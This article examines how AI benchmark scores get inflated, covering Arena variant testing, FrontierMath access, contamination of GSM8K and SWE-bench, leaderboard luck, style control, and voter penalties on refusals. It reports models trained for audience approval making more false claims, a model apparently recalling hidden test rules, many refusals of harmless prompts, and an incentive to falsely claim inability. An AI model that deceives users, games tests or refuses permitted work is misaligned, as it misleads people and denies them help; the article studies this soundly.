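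The team also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant.

### The arithmetic of picking the best variant

Arena was replying to a claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points by testing 50 variants instead of two, after 3,000 votes for each variant.

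If a developer tests 50 equally good variants, their scores will still differ because different visitors vote on them, and the highest score will belong to the luckiest variant. Assuming the random errors are normally distributed, the best of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true level. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer gains 2.25 × 5, or about 11 points, which matches Arena's figure.

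In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for the same case. They take the noise after n votes to be 347/√n, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes, and multiply it by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80. That multiplier is an approximation and is too high for numbers like 50. Using 2.25 instead lowers the result to 14. Their noise formula also leaves out ties. If a third of the votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the noise falls to 5.2 points and the gain to just under 12. Arena's published interval for Kimi K3, ±11 on 3,024 votes, also implies less noise than their formula gives, at 5.6 points. So the two sides barely disagree about equally good variants, for which the gain is small.

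The much larger claim comes from a simulation in which the variants differ. The paper reports the result inconsistently. One summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants to differ. Arena is right, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires 65.

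The next table shows how the gain grows with the number of variants. The second column is for variants that are all equally good. The third is for variants whose true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's example value. Noise is 5 points in both columns.

| Variants tested | Average gain if all are equal | Average gain if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
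| 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 27 | 10 | 41 | 2 |
| 50 | 11 | 46 | 3 |

When the variants differ, the developer gains much more from testing them. If it tests 27 variants and publishes the top score, that score will be about 41 points above the average variant's, and only about 2 of those points will be luck. The other 39 are real in the sense that Arena's voters would go on preferring this variant to the average one.

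More votes remove only the part due to luck. If the winner of 50 equally good variants has an 11-point head start from 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes from new visitors will halve it, and 30,000 will reduce it to one point. Arena is therefore right that fresh votes make the bias disappear. But a developer announces its rank on launch day, when there are hardly any fresh votes. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

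The paper calls the whole gain a bias, including the part that never disappears. The note answers that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job!" Both can be true. Suppose two companies make variants that are equally good on average and differ by the 20 points assumed above. If one company tests 27 in private and enters the best, while the other enters a single untested variant, the first will finish about 41 points ahead on average, and visitors really will prefer its model. The ranking is then right about the two models but misleading about which company is better at making them. The company that tested 27 could even make variants that were 40 points worse on average and still draw level.

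The typical difference between variants is still unclear. Cohere's two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest a standard deviation of about 25 points, but that is a guess from a single pair. Meta's two Mavericks were 144 points apart, far more than a developer would expect to gain by choosing the best of 27 variants that differed as much as Cohere's. Meta had tuned one of the Mavericks for conversation, and that probably mattered much more than the number of variants it tested.

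A gain near 100 points therefore has to come from real differences between variants, but those differences may not matter outside Arena. Arena said in its first response, quoted by The Decoder, that if private testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That would be a good defence if developers released the variant that won and if Arena's visitors wanted what other users want. Meta didn't release the variant that won, although it could have offered it for download along with the other one if it had thought it better for users. Perhaps it planned to, but its choice is at least a hint that the long, cheerful answers were more useful on Arena than in a product.

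### Access to FrontierMath

A few months before Llama 4, a fixed benchmark had caused a similar argument about access. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, the Epoch AI benchmark on which it claimed a 25% score for o3, and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support around the time OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Some mathematicians who had written problems learned of the funding only in January 2025, after a contractor complained online.

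Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke that promise.

Even a company that keeps such a promise can benefit from having the problems, because it can test several variants of a model on them and announce the best score. If a model solves about 25% of 300 problems, its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A company that tested 20 equally good variants and announced the top score would gain nearly 5 points without training on any of the problems.

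After the complaints, Epoch described a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also began publishing a statement of OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark, and when it added a tier of harder problems later in 2025, it withheld some of those solutions too. If a model does much better on the problems OpenAI has solutions for than on the others, that suggests the company has used the solutions. But with solutions to 50 problems withheld and about 250 shared, the gap would have to be about 19 percentage points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A model whose score on the shared problems was inflated by 10 points would pass the check about two times in three.

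## How much of a high score is overfitting or luck?

A benchmark score can be too high for several reasons. The developer may have had access to the questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. The questions or answers may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. The developer may have trained the model on many similar tasks without using the questions themselves, or tried many settings and kept the ones that did best on the test. Or the questions may have suited the model by chance.

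| Source of inflation | How to detect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model writes out test questions or answers that nobody gave it | Some answers are easy to guess |
| Practice on similar tasks | The score falls on altered or newly written tasks | The new tasks may be harder |
| Repeated tuning | The score falls on a second set of questions that the developer never used | The two sets may differ in other ways |
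| Luck | The lead shrinks on another random sample of questions | The second sample is subject to chance too |

Luck would inflate the top score even if no developer had looked at the test. A drop in score on new questions can come from any of the four causes, so researchers usually need a second kind of evidence to tell which one it was.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

The simplest way to measure the total inflation is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 2,108 new problems with a similar number of steps, without help from AI. Of these, 1,375 passed the checks, which included having someone else solve each problem without seeing the intended answer.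 They kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's and called the set GSM1k.

The new problems seem to be about as hard as the old ones from GSM8K, so difficulty probably doesn't explain lower scores on them. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained before GSM8K came out scored about the same on both sets.

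The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped in almost every size and version, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Even the overfitted models could do some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The small drops don't prove that the leading developers kept GSM8K out of their training data. Memorized answers help only with questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to half of a test. It gains 20 points if it could have solved 60% of the questions unaided, but only 2.5 if it could have solved 95%. Zhang and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned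 the data for that model alone.

Contamination also didn't explain all of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, but the Llemma models' scores hardly fell even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was one of the most overfitted models, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on similar problems or picked the model version with the best benchmark score.

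### Disguising familiar code

Much of the recent work concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. The bug reports and original fixes are public, so most models' training data probably includes at least some of them.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised these tasks instead of writing new ones. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. A component called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. All four models they tested did worse on the disguised tasks.

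| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's score may have dropped the most because it was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop. On its own, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by 0 to 2 points.

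The score on SWE-bench Verified might have dropped because the disguise made the tasks harder. To check, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder. But a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could easily have offset that.

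Knowing a project is also different from remembering an answer. In one task from Django, a popular tool for building websites, the model submitted the same repair for both versions, but took 37 actions with the real names and 217 with the names disguised. A programmer who knows Django would also find the bug faster. That knowledge helps customers who use Django but not a bank with its own private code, for which the lower score is probably the better guide.

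### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying software engineers to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

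For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

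The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the full benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest progress.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the instructions. The setting appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

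OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so the audit shows that contamination occurred but not how much it raised the scores.

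OpenAI had a motive to discredit the test it was abandoning, because Anthropic had often done better on it. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and other researchers have found similar problems. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the ten best scores, which fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, or about 9 points for a system that had scored 75%. On tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%.

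Recall tests need a comparison to be convincing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of tasks from outside the benchmark. Much of the apparent recall may therefore be good guessing.

Anthropic took a less drastic approach with Claude Opus 4.7. It screened SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline figures, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). This keeps the benchmark usable, but readers have to trust the developer's choice of exclusions.

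OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited this benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% were broken, at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete repair.

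In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The best systems now solve nearly all of the new version, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out memorisation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had programmers write 100 new tasks and kept 76 of them private. Private tasks protect against contamination, but outsiders can't check them for the kind of faults OpenAI's engineers found.

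### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for contamination in base models, which are trained on bulk text with little or no post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

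A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. By this strict standard, 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K counted as leaked for ERNIE. The HumanEval figure was 74% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

They then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. But this correction assumes that ERNIE couldn't have solved any of the leaked questions itself, which is very unlikely. If we instead assume that all four models could have solved the same share of their leaked questions unaided, ERNIE stays in first place as long as that share is above about 65%. However, a model may also remember questions that it didn't recite, so counting leaked questions could underestimate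 the inflation.

For post-trained models, the evidence mostly points to practice on similar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a test called MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 coding tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames. On the changed tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 62.5%, down from 75.8%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 68.0%, down from 83.8%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

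Kimi K3.1 also showed signs of having seen hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. A model could have guessed some of these rules. For example, the vocal ranges that K3.1 Pro listed for a task about harmonising a chorale are the kind found in any harmony textbook. There is stronger evidence from a task that the researchers edited to contradict a hidden rule. K3.1 kept following the old rule, while a model that was just good at guessing would have followed the new instructions.

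### Falling scores, stable rankings

A developer can also overfit without training on test questions, by making many small changes and keeping those that raise the score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the usual margins of error then no longer apply, even if the questions stay hidden, because the developer has chosen the model for its results on those particular questions.

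In practice, overfitting has often been small. Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, shows contestants a public ranking while they work but decides the winner on a separate set of data. A study of more than a hundred competitions found little substantial overfitting to the public ranking, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models to measure how much choosing a model's settings by its test score raises that score. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the speed of learning, and compared the combination that did best on the test with the one that did best on separate validation data. On two image benchmarks, these were the same in over 40% of runs. Choosing by the test did raise scores, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons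 in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Tuning all the models this way barely changed their ranking.

These results apply to small models and a few settings. A developer of large language models can also change the training data, which gives it many more ways to fit a test. The rankings held because every model got the same treatment, so a developer that tunes on the test while its rivals don't would still gain an advantage.

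Model rankings have stayed much the same despite larger drops than these. On new versions of two famous image tests, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, with little change in the order of the models. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of those drops to differences between the old and new images. For language models, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions changed the scores but largely preserved the order. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the altered coding tasks, although its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

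A buyer can often use an inflated ranking to tell which of two models is better, as long as the inflation is similar for both, but not to tell how often a model will succeed. Even the order becomes unreliable when some developers have optimized for the test much more than others. Many little-known models from near the top of a public ranking of open models did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

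### Luck at the top

Suppose five models are equally good and each would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. A tester gives each of them 500 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Suppose five equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a 500-question test. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 82.1%. The winner leads the runner-up by an average of 1.2 points without being any better. On 500 new questions it would average 80% again, a drop of about 2 points, even if no developer had cheated or tuned anything.

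As with Arena's votes, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 2,000 questions, the winner's average inflation is about 1 point instead of 2.1. The inflation is also smaller when the models find the same questions hard, because they then share part of their luck. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the 2.1 points shrink to about 1.5.

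Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this inflation for real rankings. For SWE-bench Verified, they used results from 173 entries, each a model plus the software that runs it. They randomly sampled 268 tasks from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked the entries on that sample. They compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on all 500 tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the average down because a smaller sample exaggerates luck.

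Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. Each came first in about 30% of the draws, but the third-place entry also came first in 26%. The researchers put 13 entries in the leading group because their plausible ranks overlapped.

They found the same problem on most of the benchmarks they examined. The leading group included more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were for tests with only 50 tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested the winners on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

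The size of the leading group depends on the method. It grows from 13 to 29 if the range of plausible ranks has to cover 99% of the draws instead of 80%. It shrinks to 4 if tasks from the same software project are assumed to vary together. That assumption hardly changes the estimated inflation of the top score.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. But a smaller rise can still be real, because luck had probably inflated the previous record too. The benchmark would need about 2,000 tasks to halve the 0.9 points. Checking that many would be expensive, given how many faults OpenAI's engineers found in the existing 500. A larger benchmark also wouldn't reduce contamination or remove the advantage of developers who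 choose the best of many private variants before they enter the ranking.

### How much of a benchmark would a developer have to leak?

Many rankings combine a large number of tests, so training on one of them may not be enough to reach first place. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tests each model would have to train on to come first in two collections: MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves all other scores unchanged. The table gives the median share of tests required.

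| How the ranking combines scores | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Average win rate | 78% | 92% |

With pairwise majority, a model has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tests. A model's win rate on a test is the share of models it matches or beats, and the ranking averages this rate over all tests.

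Averages are easier to manipulate than win rates because a large gain on a weak subject can make up for many small deficits. Suppose a model averages 70% on the 57 subjects and the leader averages 80%. The model is 570 points behind in total. If it scores 40% on its worst subjects, training on one of them until it scores 100% adds 60 points, so ten subjects are enough to overtake the leader. Suppose instead that the ranking uses win rates, and that on every subject the leader is second among the 22 models and the model is sixth. The model is four places behind on each subject, or 228 places in total. Training on a subject moves it to first and pushes the leader down to third, which closes the gap by six places. It needs to train on 38 subjects to draw level with the leader, however many points it gains on each.

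These figures are for a typical model, and a model already close to the top needs fewer tests. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer if the ranking used average scores, but only 5% could if it used win rates. In practice, developers would need more tests than calculated, because training rarely produces a perfect score and can make a model worse at other things.

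When models are ranked by win rate, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. Partly for this reason, HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection that had used win rates, switched to average scores for a new ranking in 2025. The Intelligence Index also averages scores, and its private tests offer some protection against overfitting.

### Telling practice from improvement

A developer that trains a model on thousands of bug reports to do well on SWE-bench Verified may well make the model better at fixing bugs.

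A method called "train-before-test" can make the comparison fairer by giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. If one model's lead then disappears, it probably came from familiarity with the task. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the result depends on the practice material. MMLU's official training questions, for example, mostly train reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The method also requires permission to train the models, which outsiders don't always have.

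A developer can learn more by testing its model, both before and after the extra training, on the public benchmark, on new questions in the same format, and on ordinary work that needs the same skill but looks different.

| What the training added | Public benchmark | New questions, same format | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the questions | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Familiarity with the format | Gain | Gain | No gain |
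| A more useful skill | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Suppose the model gains 12 points on the benchmark, 9 on the new questions and 6 on ordinary work. Then about 3 points came from memorization, repeated tuning or luck, and another 3 from familiarity with the format. The remaining 6 carried over to work that customers might pay for. The three sets don't have to be equally hard, because the developer compares gains rather than scores. But the model needs room to improve on each.

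The test needs nearly 3,000 questions in each set for a 3-point difference between two gains to be twice its standard error, assuming the model scores around 80% and all the errors are independent. Using the same questions both times reduces that number, as it does when a buyer compares two models.

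## Does training for votes change how models behave?

A model trained to win votes should move towards voters' tastes, good and bad. Researchers know a fair amount about those tastes but less about how the training changes a model's behaviour, because developers seldom publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without votes.

### What voters reward

Length strongly affects which answers users prefer. Scale AI runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers without naming the models and asks which they prefer. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers won 67% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and only 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with careful thought.

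Tone matters too. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used a language model to label the tone of answers on Arena. By Arena's figures, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some visitors had asked the model to insult them. The "very positive" label covered cheerful and highly encouraging answers, so it is the closest of these measures to flattery, but it doesn't separate praise for the user from general good cheer.

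*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Arena's votes with two other collections of human choices. Arena's voters did not seem to share the others' preference for polite answers, and they had almost no preference for less harmful answers or for answers that raised ethical considerations. Two developers could therefore both train on human preferences and end up with quite different models, depending on whose preferences they used.

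### Style control

Arena tries to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

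Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each g is the weight voters give to that difference. For length, the difference is:

z₁ = (tokens in A's answer − tokens in B's answer) / (tokens in both answers together)

Dividing by the total gives 20 extra tokens a large effect in a short answer and almost none in a long one. The program estimates the strengths and the weights together from all the votes, and it can separate them because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when they happen to write more than their opponents, the formula attributes the extra wins to length rather than to the models' strengths.

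Suppose A and B are equally strong, A's answers are three times as long, and g₁ is 0.5. Then z₁ is 0.5, the length term adds 0.25, and A wins 56% of the votes. The ordinary method would place A about 43 points ahead. With style control, A and B get the same score, because the published score estimates how voters would choose between answers of the same length and format.

When Arena introduced the method in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest weight. Scale AI found something similar a year later with its own version, which also adjusts for loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth, and adjusting for length alone produced the same drop.

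Style control can correct too much. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, and the formula may count part of that advantage as style. It can also correct too little, since a count of headers doesn't measure friendliness, agreement with the user or confident mistakes. When Arena added tone and emoji to the formula, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

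Confident mistakes are the hardest to remove, because a formula can't adjust for an error that nobody has marked. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A ranking based on satisfaction would therefore put a model that guesses above one that admits it doesn't know, even if both wrote in the same style.

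Style control also changes only the score. The votes still favour long answers, so a developer that fits a reward model to them will pass that preference on to its models unless it makes a similar correction in training.

### How refusals fare

Refusing requests is one of the main things developers teach models in safety training, and voters dislike it. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) sorted the answers in nearly 50,000 Arena contests using a program that agreed with hand labels 88% of the time. The categories included ethical refusals, made on grounds of safety, law or propriety; technical refusals, made because the model can't do something, such as look up today's gold price; and answers that carry a disclaimer but still attempt the task.

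| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 32, after adjusting for the models involved, the length of the answers and what the opponent did. If a tie counts as half a win, each refusal lowers vote share by about 35 points. A model that refuses 3% of prompts on ethical grounds would lose about one percentage point of its total vote share, or 7 points of Arena score, which is as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place in November 2026.

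Some of this penalty is deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, and many of these were harmless, such as requests for a light-hearted joke or help with cheating in a video game. Voters penalized refusals less when the tool had flagged the prompt, and when the refusal was longer or engaged with the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) likewise found that people reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help. A developer could win back many votes by refusing less often and more considerately, without making its model more dangerous.

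But the votes also penalise refusals that a developer would want to keep. Ethical refusals won 13 times for every 100 losses on unflagged prompts and 28 times for every 100 on flagged ones. A reward model fitted to those results would take about 2.0 points off a refusal of an unflagged prompt and 1.3 off a refusal of a flagged one. Safety training therefore has to add more than 1.3 points for refusing a dangerous request, without making the model refuse harmless ones. Votes can't supply that correction because they come only from the people making requests, which excludes anyone who would lose money to a scam the model helped with.

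Voters react more mildly to technical refusals than to ethical ones, so a model could lose fewer votes by falsely claiming that it is unable to help. There is little sign of this so far. In the tests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models gave ethical reasons for 70% of their refusals and cited lack of ability for 1%. The incentive may also be weaker than the table suggests, since the two kinds of refusal respond to different kinds of prompts.

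A company that ignored Arena would still feel some of this pressure from its own users. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examined logs in which the same model had refused a prompt in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another. This comes close to a random experiment, because chance partly determines which answer a model gives. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal clearly lowered the chance that the user would send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

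Simple comparisons can overstate how much refusals drive users away. Users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model answers.

Users who dislike refusals can also switch to another model. Using Arena's data, Kireyev and Vitorino estimate in *User preferences for large language model refusals* (2025) that strict moderation by the makers of closed models lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. A developer whose models refuse more than its rivals' models loses some of those users as well as their votes.

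### Training models to win an audience

Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known example of tuning for votes, but Meta has not published enough about the training to show what made its answers so long and cheerful.

El and Zou (2025) published an experiment on this question, *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

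They tested the trained models against the untrained versions on new items, and had GPT-4o check each message for deception and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of the choices minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
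| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In a pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", but the product description did not mention silicone. False claims could increase without anyone rewarding lying, because the audience liked specific, enthusiastic pitches and had no way to check them.

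The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from two different models. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. Some of the changes are also tiny. Llama's false sales claims rose by 0.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the spread between three checks of the untrained model (1.8% to 2.5%). Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence, because false claims nearly tripled and the repeated checks agreed closely.

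El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts rather than by short biographies. The models gained at least as much on average, and misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common. But false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can therefore make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends on the audience.

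El and Zou's simulated customers predicted real people's choices well. People chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated customers chose them 55.9% of the time. El and Zou did not run this test for elections or social media. The participants, however, only said which description would make them more likely to buy. A real customer who receives a plastic case can return it and leave a bad review, which might teach a model trained on actual sales to be more careful. Arena's voters are closer to the simulated customers, because they usually vote soon after reading and may never learn that an answer was wrong.

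### Votes for usefulness, and the reaction to GPT-5

People often vote for an answer because it is better. In Scale AI's comparisons, the versions of Claude that reasoned before answering did better on difficult prompts than the versions that didn't, but had no clear advantage on easier ones. Difficulty should have made little difference if people were voting only for charm. Longer answers may also win partly because they contain something the shorter ones left out.

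Taste in tone can also be a real preference. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) described the loss of the older model as the biggest complaint among users on Reddit. Ars Technica's *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* (2025) reported that people were upset about broken workflows and losing "AI friends". Within a day, Altman promised paying subscribers that they could keep GPT-4o. A week later, he promised a warmer GPT-5 and more control over its personality, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025).

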